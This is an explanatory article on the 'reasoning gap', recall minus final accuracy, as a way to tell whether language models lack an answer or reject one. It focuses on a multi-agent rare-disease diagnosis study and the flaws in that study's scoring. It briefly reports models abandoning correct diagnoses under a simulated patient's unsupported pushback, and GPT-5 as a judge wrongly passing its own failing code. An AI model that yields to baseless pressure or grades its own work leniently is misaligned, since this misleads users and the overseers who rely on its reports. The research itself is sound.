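# Missing knowledge or poor judgement? The reasoning gap as a measure of why language models answer wrongly

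## Why a wrong answer needs a cause

Large language models are programs that generate text, and people use them to answer questions such as which disease fits a patient's symptoms, which fault brought down a computer system, or which rule governs a legal case. Researchers usually grade a model by its accuracy, the share of questions it answers correctly, but accuracy doesn't show why the other answers were wrong. The right answer may never have come up while the model was working, or it may have come up and the model chose another. Almasoud (2026), in *Evaluating Multi-Agent LLM Architectures for Rare Disease Diagnosis*, called the first retrieval failure and the second adjudication failure, and proposed the reasoning gap to tell them apart. The gap is the share of cases in which the correct answer appears anywhere in the record of the model's work (the recall) minus the share in which the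 final answer is correct (the final accuracy). If the correct answer appears in 60% of the records and the model gives it as the final answer in 45% of cases, the gap is 15 percentage points.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) includes the question "Which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?" The answer is Oasis. One model might name another band because its training never connected Oasis with the club. A second model might list Oasis along with two other bands, decide that Oasis was too famous for so small a venue, and name the same wrong band. Both models score zero if only the final answers are marked, so a separate measure of why they answered wrongly would be useful. Calderon and colleagues are most interested in a third possibility, that a model may hold the fact but fail to retrieve it when the question comes from an unfamiliar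 direction. Such a model could say where Oasis played its first gig but not which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

The complaint also applies to tests of more than trivia. In *AbductionBench*, Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues (2026) raise it about 27 datasets in which a model has to find the best explanation for some evidence, in fields from medicine to cybersecurity. In *KLEAR*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) raise it about Korean exam questions, where a low score could mean that a model lacks the relevant knowledge or applies it badly.

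### From stored fact to final answer

It helps to follow the right answer through the stages it has to survive. For the Boardwalk question they are:

1. Stored: training has left the connection between Oasis and the club somewhere in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
2. Brought to mind: the model gets at that connection while working on this particular question.
3. Written down as a candidate: the word "Oasis" appears in the model's text as a possible answer.
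4. Kept under consideration: the model goes on weighing Oasis instead of dropping it.
5. Chosen: the model gives Oasis as its final answer.

A log, the saved text of everything the model wrote on the way to its answer, gives direct evidence about what the model wrote down and what it chose. It gives patchier evidence about what stayed under consideration. When the correct answer is missing from the text, the log gives no evidence about whether the model had stored it or brought it to mind. "Retrieval failure" therefore means only that the correct answer is absent from the log. The model may not have stored the fact, it may have stored the fact but been unable to retrieve it, or the fact may have played some part in the computation without being written down.

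Salimi and colleagues tried to measure the "kept under consideration" stage. They used language models to split each piece of written reasoning into steps and to judge whether the correct hypothesis was still being considered. The rate was 0.36 where the final answer was right and 0.16 where it was wrong. Salimi and colleagues point out that the scoring uses the correct answer as its reference, so the difference partly restates which answers were right. The rate is low even for correct answers, probably because the correct hypothesis tends to appear late, with its presence peaking in the last fifth of the reasoning.

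The contents of a log also depend on what the model was asked to write. In one of the *AbductionBench* tests, a model reads evidence about a cyberattack in four to six instalments and names a culprit after each. Of 400 such episodes, about 320 ended with the wrong name, and only two of those had started with the right one. The test asked for a single name each time, with the models' built-in reasoning switched off or set to its minimum, so the log would not show whether the true culprit was a close second. Almost all of these errors therefore look like retrieval failures, though some may not be.

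### The material researchers work with

A model's trace is the reasoning it writes before its answer. Many models produce one by default, and others do so when a prompt asks them to think step by step. A trace is the obvious place to look for a rejected answer, though Salimi and colleagues treat traces as outputs, not as records of internal computation. A trace can include a candidate that had no bearing on the model's choice and omit things that influenced it.

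The candidate pool is the set of possible answers from which the model chooses its final one. Scores depend heavily on whether the model generates these candidates itself or the examiner supplies them, as in a multiple-choice test. For example, ART, a dataset in *AbductionBench*, asks for the explanation that best connects two observations. The systems tested averaged 84.5% when they could pick from supplied explanations and 38.2% when they had to produce their own. Part of that gap is luck, since random guessing between two options is right half the time. A multiple-choice test also includes the correct answer among the options even if the model knows nothing about the subject, so the answer's presence in the pool is not evidence of knowledge in such a test.

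A judge model is a language model that scores answers or chooses between them. Researchers need one when the same right answer can take many forms. For instance, the hacking group Sednit is also called APT28, and a program that compares text would mark one of those names wrong. However, any error the judge makes carries over into the result. Salimi and colleagues read through samples of their judge's verdicts but did not systematically measure how often it was right.

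In a multi-agent system, several instances of one model, or several different models, take on different roles and pass text to one another. Almasoud, for example, had a "resident" list three diagnoses, a "senior resident" cut them to two and an "attending physician" pick one. Such systems are convenient for studying rejected answers because every handover produces text. A single model that gives only its diagnosis leaves no log to search, so it has no recall score.

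Repeated sampling is another way around the missing log. Models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers on different tries. Coverage, also written pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k tries is correct. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* on 1,158 problems that a small model, Qwen3-4B, solved at most a quarter of the time. The larger Qwen3-8B got 15.3% of them right on a single try, and at least one of eight tries was right for 34.2%. So the model could produce the right answer to many of these problems, but someone would still have had to pick it out from the wrong ones.

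### A precedent in radiology

Researchers who study human error sorted misses this way long before language models existed. In 1978 Kundel, Nodine and Carmody recorded the eye movements of clinicians searching chest X-rays for lung nodules, small spots that can be a sign of cancer. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) describes the resulting scheme. A miss was a search error if the clinician's eyes never landed on the nodule (about 30% of misses), a recognition error if they landed on it only briefly (about 25%), and a decision error if they stayed on it or kept returning but the clinician still reported nothing (about 45%).

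The line between recognition and decision is a convention. Brunyé, Drew and colleagues (2019), in *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*, put it at 600 milliseconds of looking, but a judgement need not begin at exactly that moment. Gaze is a trace of thinking and gives only indirect evidence of it. *Finding lung nodules with and without comparative visual scanning* (Carmody, Nodine and Kundel, 1981) provides some independent support for the idea that radiologists consider and reject some of the nodules they miss. In 86% of the cases where radiologists fixated a nodule but did not report it, their eyes had moved from the nodule to another part of the film and back. Carmody and colleagues took this to mean that the radiologist had noticed a possible abnormality, compared it with normal anatomy and decided against it.

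Carmody and colleagues also describe an attempt to reduce missed nodules by making radiologists look at every part of the film. The researchers divided films into six sections and had radiologists inspect them one at a time. The radiologists found no more nodules than when they saw the whole film, and they raised 37% more false alarms. In the earlier work, about 70% of the missed nodules were ones the radiologist had looked at, so the method addressed the less common cause of misses. It probably also made radiologists worse at judging what they saw, because it removed the surrounding anatomy they use for comparison.

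### Matching the remedy to the cause

The same mistake is easy to make with language models. If a fact is absent, the model needs more training or a document that contains the fact. If the fact is stored but out of reach, Calderon and colleagues expect more benefit from the later phases of training, which affect how a model uses the facts it has stored. If the model wrote down the right answer and then rejected it, adding facts may be a waste of effort, and the fix should target how the answer is chosen, such as the instructions for weighing candidates or the judge model that picks among them.

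Lee and colleagues have some experimental evidence that the distinction matters in practice. They interrupted small models partway through reasoning that had led to a wrong answer, inserted a short text, and let the model continue several times from that point. The text was a nudge to double-check, a relevant hint from a stronger model that did not give away the answer, or a hint for an unrelated problem. At what they call knowledge bottlenecks, points from which no continuation had reached the right answer, the unrelated hint did very little and the nudge only slightly more, while the relevant hint helped substantially. The nudge was mainly useful at what they call execution bottlenecks, where some continuations had already succeeded.

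This distinction doesn't correspond exactly to the one between retrieval and adjudication failure, because a model that could have reached an answer didn't necessarily write it down and reject it. The boundary is also an estimate, since a model that fails eight times might succeed on the ninth try. Lee and colleagues therefore describe it in terms of what is practically reachable. Still, it would be odd to keep telling a model to think harder where that has been shown to help so little.

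The mix of causes depends heavily on the questions. Kim and colleagues collected 5,808 wrong answers from three Korean models and had GPT-5.4 read the traces and label the main fault. On questions that needed only a remembered fact, 69.8% of the errors were failures of knowledge and 21.1% were failures to apply it. On questions that also required fitting a rule to a case, the two were about equally common. A developer who saw only the overall accuracy could not know which problem to work on.

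Those two groups of questions also require different knowledge, so Kim and colleagues built new questions that require the same knowledge as existing ones but make it harder to apply. Among the three Korean models' errors, the share that came from applying knowledge badly rose from 37.3% to 76.9%. These failures persisted even when the researchers supplied the required knowledge, as expected if missing knowledge was not the cause. If a model improves when given a fact, that is weaker evidence that it lacked the fact, because a clear statement might help even a model that already knew it.

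### Names that mean other things

In this field, "retrieval" more commonly means fetching text from an outside store for the model to read. Document retrieval can succeed in a case of retrieval failure, if the model reads the right page but never writes down the right answer. "Recall" is also ambiguous. Calderon and colleagues use it to mean accessing a stored fact, whereas in Almasoud's subtraction it is a count of cases in which the correct answer appeared.

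"Reasoning gap" is worse, because at least three other quantities share the name, all of them from tests of mathematics. Srivastava, M B and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap*, turned fixed test questions into small programs that generate new versions. One original question is to find the probability that the two E's end up apart when someone shuffles the letters of SIXTEEN. The program substitutes other words. GPT-4 solved the original but only one of three new versions. Their gap is the relative fall in accuracy when a model must solve the new versions as well as the original, so a fall from 50% to 20% is a gap of 60%. It ranged from 58.35% to 80.31% for the models of that time.

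*Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (2024) measures the gap on pairs of school problems in which the answer to one is an input to the other. A model that solves each problem in a pair 80% of the time should solve about 64% of the pairs (0.8 × 0.8). The gap is the model's actual score minus this expected score, so a model that scored 50% would have a gap of −14 points. *UGMathBench* (2025) has three versions of every problem and defines the gap as the average accuracy minus the share of problems solved in all three versions. A model that got exactly two versions of each problem right would average 67% and have a gap of 67 points. All of these measures compare scores across changed or combined questions, without any check of whether the right answer appeared in work the model discarded.

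## The study that introduced the reasoning gap

Some developers of medical AI split a diagnosis among several agents, hoping the team will catch mistakes that one model would make alone. Almasoud wanted to know whether this works and which way of organising the team works best. One of the teams did far worse than a single model, and the reasoning gap partly explained why.

### The cases

The test used 302 descriptions of patients with rare diseases, in 33 categories ranging from allergies to heart malformations. Chen and colleagues had compiled them from real case reports for a 2025 study, using categories from Orphanet, a database of rare diseases. Each description gives the patient's medical history, examination findings and first test results. The diagnosis in the original case report serves as the correct answer.

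Almasoud used the versions that stop at the first consultation, when a doctor would still be missing much of the information. Chen and colleagues had tested their own system, in which four AI "doctors" discuss each case under a supervisor, on the same patients. *A Review of Multi-Agent AI Systems for Biological and Clinical Data Analysis* reports that this system's most likely diagnosis was right in 34.11% of cases at the first consultation and in 53.86% with complete information.

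Some of the wrong answers on these cases probably come from missing test results rather than missing knowledge or poor judgement. A model might think of the true disease and set it aside because the evidence so far favours another. That could be a sensible decision, but Almasoud's measure would count it as an adjudication failure.

### Four arrangements

Every agent was GPT-5.1, a model from OpenAI. Only the instructions and the order of work differed:

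- In the single-agent arrangement, which served as the control, one "Expert Medical Diagnostician" read the case and gave the most likely diagnosis, with no written reasoning.
- In the hierarchical arrangement, the Resident, Senior Resident and Attending Physician mentioned earlier cut three diagnoses to two and then to one.
- In the adversarial arrangement, a Proposer suggested a diagnosis and a Critic looked for evidence against it. The Critic had to do this however strong the diagnosis seemed. The Proposer then wrote a rebuttal, and a Judge read the exchange and decided.
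- In the collaborative arrangement, a Pathologist, an Internist and a Radiologist each analysed the case without seeing the others' work. A Chairman then read the case and the three opinions and settled on one diagnosis.

Almasoud writes that the Chairman reviewed the patient's data, but says only that the Judge reviewed the exchange of arguments. The Judge may therefore have decided without seeing the case itself, which would be a serious handicap. This is uncertain because the published prompts are only outlines.

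### How the scoring works

Almasoud used another instance of GPT-5.1 as a judge model (separate from the Judge in the debate) to score each final answer against the correct diagnosis. An exact match or a recognised synonym scored 10 points, so "PCOS" counted the same as "Stein-Leventhal syndrome", an older name for the condition. A disease in the same family, or a direct parent or subtype of the correct one, scored 5. For example, "muscular dystrophy" would score 5 if the patient had Duchenne muscular dystrophy, one form of it. Anything unrelated scored 0.

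The accuracy score is the average number of points, multiplied by ten to give a percentage. An accuracy of 50% could mean that half the answers were exactly right and the rest were wrong, or that every answer was a near miss. The score is therefore not the share of cases with a correct final answer, which is what "final accuracy" would normally mean.

Almasoud scored recall more simply, searching the full log of each case for the correct diagnosis by "strict keyword matching" and giving 10 points if it was there and 0 if it wasn't. Almasoud calls the average, again as a percentage, Reasoning Recall. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) had already used that name in *MedCaseReasoning* for the share of a clinician's reasons for a diagnosis that also appear in a model's trace. Like Almasoud, they tested models on a set of 302 cases, but theirs came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

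These are the results:

| Arrangement | Recall | Accuracy | Reasoning gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | no score | 48.5% | no score |
| Hierarchical | 54.0% | 50.0% | 4.0 |
| Collaborative | 51.3% | 49.8% | 1.5 |
| Adversarial | 44.0% | 27.3% | 16.7 |

Almasoud describes the hierarchical arrangement as the best of the four, but it beat the collaborative one by the equivalent of about one half-credit answer in 302 cases, and the single agent by four or five full-credit answers. Almasoud reports no confidence intervals or repeat runs. For a score near 50% on 302 cases, the usual 95% interval would extend up to 5.6 points either way. Testing every arrangement on the same patients removes some of that noise, but probably not enough to rank the top three. The adversarial arrangement, however, scored 21 points below the single agent, a drop much too large to put down to chance.

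### Did forced criticism cause the drop?

Almasoud's explanation is that the debate often produced the right diagnosis but the Judge rejected it. Almasoud read the logs and describes two ways this happened. Sometimes the Proposer was right, but the Critic, which had to object to something, created enough doubt to change the outcome. Other times the Critic brought up the right disease, but the Proposer's rebuttal persuaded the Judge to keep the original wrong answer. Almasoud doesn't say how often each happened.

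Objections without new evidence can plausibly move a model off its diagnosis. Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient Is Always Right?*, had nine models diagnose a case and then face a simulated patient who insisted on a different, incorrect condition. The patient added no new symptoms, yet the models changed their leading diagnosis in 42.7% of conversations. A patient who only expressed mild doubt, without naming any disease, changed the leading diagnosis more often than most of the patients who argued for a particular one. However, the models in that experiment were defending their own diagnoses, whereas the Judge in Almasoud's debate had no earlier answer to defend or abandon.

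Almasoud's other evidence is the average score, from 0 to 10, in each disease category. In allergic diseases, the single agent scored 10.00 and the debate scored 4.00. In childhood rheumatology, they scored 10.00 and 5.00. In malformations of the heart, all four arrangements scored 1.25. Almasoud concludes that debate did the most harm in the easiest categories, because a Critic that must object will create doubt even where there shouldn't be any.

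The problem with this argument is that a score of 1.25 can fall by at most 1.25 points. The pattern looks different when the loss from debate is measured as a proportion of the single agent's score. The score fell by 60% in allergic diseases and 50% in childhood rheumatology, but by 70% in gastroenterology (6.25 to 1.88) and 67% in infectious diseases (3.75 to 1.25), where the single agent had scored much lower.

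The categories are also small, averaging about nine patients each. The childhood rheumatology scores are consistent with a group of just three patients. The best category result for teamwork was in respiratory disease, where the collaborative arrangement scored 5.00 and the single agent 1.43. Almasoud credits the combination of several specialist perspectives, but this result calls for the same caution because the scores are consistent with a group of seven patients.

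The breadth of the decline is stronger evidence than the result in any one category. The debate scored lower than the single agent in 28 of the 33 categories, the same in three, and higher only in bone disease and thoracic surgery.

The best evidence for Almasoud's explanation may be the comparison with the single agent, which doesn't involve the reasoning gap. The Proposer's opening task was much the same as the single agent's whole task, and the same judge model scored the final answers from the debate and the single agent by the same rules. If the Proposer started out about as accurate as the single agent, the later steps of the debate lowered accuracy by about 21 points. Almasoud could have checked this directly by having the judge model score the Proposer's first answer, but reports no such score.

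Even then, the requirement to criticise might not be to blame, because a Judge who couldn't see the case might do badly with any kind of critic. Testing this would take a second debate in which the Critic was free to agree. The Judge may also have sometimes retreated to a vaguer answer, such as "muscular dystrophy" after an argument about Duchenne. That answer would lose five points even though the Judge hadn't entirely rejected the right idea.

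Almasoud also concludes that debate "increases idea generation", which is hard to reconcile with the table, where the adversarial team had the lowest recall of the three.

### Two different rules for a correct answer

The most important weakness of the measure is that recall and accuracy use different definitions of "correct". Suppose the correct diagnosis is recorded as Stein-Leventhal syndrome, and every agent writes "PCOS". The judge model would give the final answer full marks, but a strict search for "Stein-Leventhal syndrome" would count the diagnosis as never mentioned. A near miss such as "muscular dystrophy" causes a similar problem, because it adds five points to accuracy and nothing to recall. Both problems make the gap smaller than it would be under a single definition.

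Other errors make the gap larger, because a keyword search can't distinguish a disease that an agent seriously considered from one it mentioned only to dismiss. If a Critic writes that the symptoms "could not be sarcoidosis" and the patient turns out to have sarcoidosis, the log scores 10 for recall. This seems most likely to happen in the adversarial arrangement, where one agent's job is to object. It's therefore hard to say whether 16.7 points is too high or too low.

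The choice of matching rule can greatly change the score. For 500 unusual cases, Singh (2026), in *NSIDDx*, scored the same lists of five diagnoses under different rules. The correct diagnosis appeared on the list in 6.6% of cases if the whole name had to match exactly, in 34.4% if it only had to share significant words, and in 75.2% if a program judged the meanings to be similar. These figures exaggerate the problem for Almasoud, because looking for a name anywhere in a long log is more forgiving than requiring an entire answer to match, and the test of similar meaning may have accepted some diseases that were merely related. Singh also used a small model, compressed to run on an ordinary computer. Still, a measure that subtracts one score from another becomes unreliable if there is much variation of this kind.

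A strict scoring rule need not miss many correct answers if the system uses standard names. *Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases* (2026) scored answers both by comparing the diseases' catalogue numbers and by using a judge model that accepted synonyms. On 370 cases, GPT-5.4 scored 34.3% by catalogue number and 35.1% with the judge model. A more elaborate system scored 55.9% and 58.6%. Comparing catalogue numbers already accounted for the synonyms that a word search would miss.

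Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*, took a similar approach to answers in ordinary language. They used software to match each diagnosis to an entry in Mondo, a structured catalogue of diseases that includes synonyms and shows which conditions are types of others. They counted a diagnosis as correct if it was the right disease or a slightly broader term for it. They automated this partly because people often disagree too. In an earlier study they mention, two scorers gave the same mark only 66% of the time. Almasoud could have used a catalogue like this to score both the logs and the final answers, which would have removed most of the mismatch.

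### A recall score that looks too low

The mismatch seems to have had a real effect. The correct diagnosis appeared in 44.0% of the adversarial logs, while the single agent's accuracy was 48.5%. The adversarial log begins with the Proposer doing roughly what the single agent did, and the Critic could only add to the diseases mentioned. If the Proposer were as good as the single agent, the right diagnosis should therefore appear in the log at least as often as the single agent gives it. Instead, recall was 4.5 points lower than the single agent's accuracy, a difference of about 14 patients.

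There are several possible explanations:

- The single agent's score includes half credit for near misses, while recall has no half credit. If near misses made up just 9% of the single agent's answers, they would account for the entire difference.
- The keyword search may have missed synonyms, abbreviations and different word orders that the judge model accepted.
- The judge model may have been too generous to the single agent.
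- The Proposer may have been worse than the single agent. It had a different prompt, and a model that expects an argument might choose a diagnosis that is easier to defend.
- The arrangements ran separately, and GPT-5.1 may give different answers to the same case on different occasions.

The scoring rules seem the most likely cause, since near misses and synonyms are common in rare-disease diagnosis and both would shift the results in the observed direction. But the published averages fit any of these explanations, or a mixture of them. A count of how many answers received 10, 5 and 0 points would make it much easier to tell the explanations apart.

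If the keyword search missed a lot of correct diagnoses, Almasoud's main conclusion could be stronger than it looks. The debate would have raised the right answer more than 44.0% of the time and still had an accuracy of 27.3%. But the hierarchical and collaborative gaps would also grow, and we can't know whether all three would grow by the same amount.

### Different numbers of candidates

The arrangements also differed in how many chances they gave the model to name the right disease. The Resident in the hierarchical arrangement had to list three diagnoses. The three specialists in the collaborative arrangement could name three different diseases, but they were the same model reading the same case, so they may often have agreed. The Proposer in the debate put forward one diagnosis, and the Critic, according to the outline of its instructions, was asked for contradictions, not alternatives.

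Longer lists of possible diagnoses contain the right one more often, even without any extra knowledge in the model. On these same 302 cases, the older model GPT-4 named the right disease as its most likely diagnosis 19.65% of the time, but included it among its possible diagnoses 34.55% of the time, according to the review of multi-agent systems. Reese and colleagues found the same pattern in 5,213 cases of genetic disease. The best language model they tested put the right diagnosis first in 23.6% of cases, in the top three in 31.2% and in the top ten in 36.8%.

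Almasoud attributes the hierarchical arrangement's high recall to its structure, which narrows a broad list at each stage. However, the extra recall might come simply from asking for three answers. A useful comparison would be a single agent told to list three diagnoses and then pick one, which would need only one prompt.

That comparison would also give the table a baseline gap for a model working alone, which it now lacks. Without one, it's hard to know whether the 4.0-point gap comes from the hierarchical arrangement or whether GPT-5.1 would show it anyway.

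*CLExEval* (2026) similarly measures how often a single model's trace contains the correct diagnosis but its final answer does not. Traces from commercial models can be hard to obtain. Wu and colleagues could not score the reasoning of o3, another OpenAI model, because OpenAI's API did not return the full trace. Almasoud also used OpenAI's API and might have had the same difficulty, but could still have asked GPT-5.1 to write down the diagnoses it was considering.

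### Can GPT-5.1 mark its own work?

Language models sometimes favour their own answers when they act as judges. Almasoud acknowledges this but argues that giving the judge model the correct diagnosis and a fixed set of rules left little room for bias. Almasoud adds that the same model judged all four arrangements, so any remaining bias should affect them equally.

Clear rules do not remove the bias entirely. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked models to judge whether code would pass certain tests, then ran the tests to check. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time. But when code failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to say wrongly that it passed when GPT-5 had written the code as when an unrelated model had. On a test of medical conversations, GPT-5 overrated its own answers by about four points compared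 with a panel of judges.

These results are for GPT-5, not GPT-5.1, and predicting whether code will run is harder than comparing the names of two diseases, which a judge model can do well. The developers of RareArena, a collection of rare-disease cases, also used a three-level scale and compared GPT-4o's scores with those of two clinicians. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) reports agreement on the top diagnosis of 0.95 and 0.97, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. That paper also tightened the rule for partial credit by accepting a broader disease category only if it contained fewer than ten specific disorders. Almasoud's "exact same family" leaves more to the judge model, and Almasoud reports no comparison with human scores.

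The argument that the bias is constant works reasonably well for comparing the arrangements' accuracy. GPT-5.1 wrote the answers in every arrangement, so there is no obvious reason for its scoring to favour one of them. If the judge model was too lenient, this probably raised the debate's score most, because the debate produced more wrong answers that could be marked correct. The real drop in accuracy might therefore be even bigger. The argument doesn't work for the reasoning gap, because the judge model scored only the final answers, while the recall score came from a keyword search. Lenient scoring would raise accuracy without changing recall, which would make the gap smaller.

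### The limitations Almasoud lists

Almasoud notes that the study used only one model and recommends repeating it with others, such as Claude, Llama and Gemini. The results also might not apply to common illnesses, since all the patients had rare ones. A real diagnosis takes place over time, as the doctor asks questions and orders tests, whereas these agents worked from a fixed description. The hierarchical and collaborative arrangements used much more computing than the single agent for a gain of less than two points. Almasoud suggests that a system might choose the arrangement to suit the case, such as a single agent for routine patients and a collaborative team when several organs are involved.

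Almasoud does not list the different scoring rules among the limitations. The accuracy scores alone are enough to decide which team to use, so the difference in scoring rules matters more to anyone who wants to use the reasoning gap elsewhere.

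## What subtracting accuracy from recall measures

Even with one scoring rule for everything, the reasoning gap wouldn't show which cases differ, because recall and final accuracy are totals over all the cases. A system can reject many right answers and still have a small gap.

### Four kinds of case

In each case the log either contains the correct answer or doesn't, and the final answer is either right or wrong. The letters in this table stand for the number of cases of each kind:

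| | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer in the log | a | b |
| Correct answer not in the log | c | d |

The b cases are the adjudication failures. With n cases in all, recall is (a + b)/n and final accuracy is (a + c)/n. When we subtract, a drops out:

gap = (b − c)/n

The gap is the share of cases in which the log contained the right answer but the final answer was wrong, minus the share in which the final answer was right although the log didn't contain it. It equals the rate of adjudication failure only if the second share, c, is zero.

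Suppose a system has a recall of 60% and an accuracy of 45% on 100 cases. The 15-point gap could arise because it rejected the right answer 15 times and never gave a right answer from outside the log (b = 15, c = 0). It could also arise because the system rejected the right answer 30 times but gave 15 right answers that weren't in the log (b = 30, c = 15).

Almasoud also calls the gap the "Rejection Error", which is accurate only in the first situation. If the final answer has to come from the log, and the same rule for correctness applies to both, then c must be zero. The hierarchical arrangement roughly met the first condition, because the Attending Physician had to pick from a shortlist. The Chairman and the Judge had no such restriction and could have named a disease that nobody had raised.

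The value of c also depends on whether the log includes the final answer. If it does, every right final answer is also in the log, so c is zero as long as both are scored by the same rule. Almasoud searched "full interaction logs" but gives only earlier steps as examples, such as the Resident's list, so it is unclear whether those logs include the final answer.

Different scoring rules can also create false c cases. If the judge model accepted a synonym that the keyword search missed, the case would count as "not in the log, final answer right".

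### A gap of zero with 18 lost answers

The two kinds of case can cancel each other exactly. In *LLM-as-an-Improver* (Tomihari and Ichikawa, 2026), Gemma 4 31B wrote five programs for each of 1,055 coding problems and then judged which was best. If the programs looked unreliable, the model wrote three more (two repairs and one fresh attempt) and chose again from the original winner and any new programs that passed basic checks.

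At least one of the original five programs was correct on 938 problems. The final program was also correct on 938, so the gap measured against the original five is zero. But the final program was wrong on 18 problems that at least one of the original five had solved, and correct on 18 of the 117 that none of them had solved. In the table's notation, a = 920, b = 18, c = 18 and d = 99.

Tomihari and Ichikawa compared this with a simpler method that only ranks the original five programs. That method solved 924 problems, a gap of 14 problems, or 1.3 points. Because it couldn't add new programs, all 14 are problems where it failed to choose a correct one. Of the two methods, the one with the larger gap lost fewer right answers.

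A more complete log would have prevented the cancellation. If recall also counted the repaired programs, it would cover at least 956 problems (the original 938 plus the 18 that the repaired programs solved), and the gap would be at least 1.7 points.

Almasoud's reading of the collaborative arrangement has the same problem. It takes the gap of 1.5 points as a sign that the Chairman rarely overruled the specialists, but the gap would be about the same if the Chairman had rejected the right diagnosis in 20 cases and reached it unaided in 15 others.

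### Dividing up the errors

The gap is more informative next to the other part of the error. Every wrong answer lowers accuracy, and the total splits into two pieces:

1 − accuracy = (1 − recall) + gap

If c is zero, the first piece is the rate of retrieval failure and the second is the rate of adjudication failure. If c isn't zero, the first piece is too large by c/n and the second is too small by the same amount.

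A related measure, the conversion rate, is how often the system finally chooses the correct answer when that answer has appeared, or a/(a + b). *Correct but Unselectable* (Ma, Tang and colleagues, 2026) shows that final accuracy equals recall times conversion rate when the system must pick from its candidate pool and the same program reads both the candidate answers and the final answer. Under those conditions, dividing accuracy by recall gives the conversion rate. Otherwise, it gives (a + c)/(a + b), which is too high.

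These are the results for Almasoud's three teams, on the assumption that c is zero:

| Arrangement | Total error (points) | Answer not in log | Gap | Conversion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 50.0 | 46.0 | 4.0 | 93% |
| Collaborative | 50.2 | 48.7 | 1.5 | 97% |
| Adversarial | 72.7 | 56.0 | 16.7 | 62% |

The numbers are only illustrative, because Almasoud scored recall and accuracy by different rules. If we take them at face value, most of the error in every arrangement comes from cases where the right diagnosis never appeared, even in the debate. The hierarchical team was 22.7 points more accurate than the adversarial team, with 10.0 points coming from higher recall and 12.7 from a smaller gap between recall and accuracy.

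This division slightly overstates the contribution of recall, because it counts every extra right answer in the log as an extra right final answer. The debate converted only 62% of the right answers in its log into right final answers. Raising its recall to the hierarchical team's 54.0% at the same conversion rate would have added 6.2 points of accuracy, while raising its conversion rate to 93% at the same recall would have added 13.4. The remaining 3.1 points require both improvements.

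The subtraction also gives the most that better selection could add to accuracy. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026) defines the oracle gap as the score of a perfect chooser minus the score of some reference answer, with the candidate pool held fixed. If this gap is small, no method of choosing from the pool can help much. On Almasoud's figures, a perfect Attending Physician would have added about four points.

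Very different systems can have similar gaps. *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* (Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues, 2026) reports how often three older models included the right diagnosis in a list of ten, and how often they put it first, for 392 published cases. If we treat the first item as the final answer, the gap is 32.1 points for GPT-4 and 31.6 for LLaMA 2. But GPT-4's list lacked the right diagnosis in only 13.3% of cases, against 45.4% for LLaMA 2. Their conversion rates, the share of lists containing the right diagnosis that ranked it first, were 63% and 42%. LLaMA 2 was worse at both finding the diagnosis and ranking it, but its gap was slightly smaller because its lists included the right diagnosis less often.

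### How partial credit can make the gap negative

Almasoud's accuracy score gives half credit for a near miss, and the recall score does not. A small example shows what this can do. Imagine ten patients. The correct diagnosis appears in five of the logs, and the system chooses it four times and rejects it once for an unrelated disease. In the other five cases the correct diagnosis never appears, but some of the final answers are close enough to earn half credit:

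| Near misses in the other five cases | Recall | Accuracy score | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 10 |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 4 | 50% | 60% | −10 |

The system rejected one right answer in every row. A near miss can also increase the gap. If the log contains the exact diagnosis but the final answer is vaguer, the case adds half an adjudication failure.

Real results can turn negative in the same way. Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, tested a system called CaBot on patients whose doctors had referred them to a US research network for undiagnosed diseases. For the 26 patients who eventually received a diagnosis through the network, they scored CaBot's answers by two rules:

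| Rule | Anywhere in CaBot's answer | CaBot's top choice |
|---|---|---|
| Right broad category | 16 | 14 |
| Right specific disease or gene | 13 | 12 |

The gap is two patients under the broad rule and one under the specific rule. Almasoud scored recall more strictly than the final answer. If we did the same, the gap would be 13 − 14, or minus one patient. If we did the opposite, it would be four patients. A finance benchmark discussed later also has a negative gap.

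Recall and accuracy could both include half credit if the judge model scored every candidate in the log on the same scale as the final answer. Recall would then be the average of the best score available in each case, and the gap would be the credit the system lost by not choosing the best candidate. The gap couldn't be negative as long as the final answer came from the log.

### Longer lists have bigger gaps

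The gap also depends on how many answers a system writes down. The best language model that Reese and colleagues tested put the right diagnosis first in 23.6% of cases. The gap is 7.6 percentage points if we count only its top three diagnoses as the candidate pool and 13.2 if we count its top ten, even though its lists and final answers are the same in both calculations.

A better system can have the larger gap. Reese and colleagues ran the same cases through Exomiser, a conventional diagnostic program that isn't a language model. It ranked the right disease first in 35.5% of cases and in the top ten in 58.5%, a gap of 23.0 points. Exomiser was right far more often than the language model, and its conversion rate was only slightly lower, at 61% against 64%, yet the gap alone would make its judgement seem much worse.

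The gap would grow with the number of attempts even if the quality of selection never changed. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) has an example in which each attempt at a problem has a 10% chance of being right, and a selector finds the right answer 88% of the time when there is one. With five attempts, recall would be 41.0%, accuracy 36.0% and the gap 4.9 points. With 20 attempts, they would be 87.8%, 77.3% and 10.5 points. Accuracy and the gap would both more than double. In practice, the 88% would probably fall with more attempts, because extra wrong answers can displace a right one.

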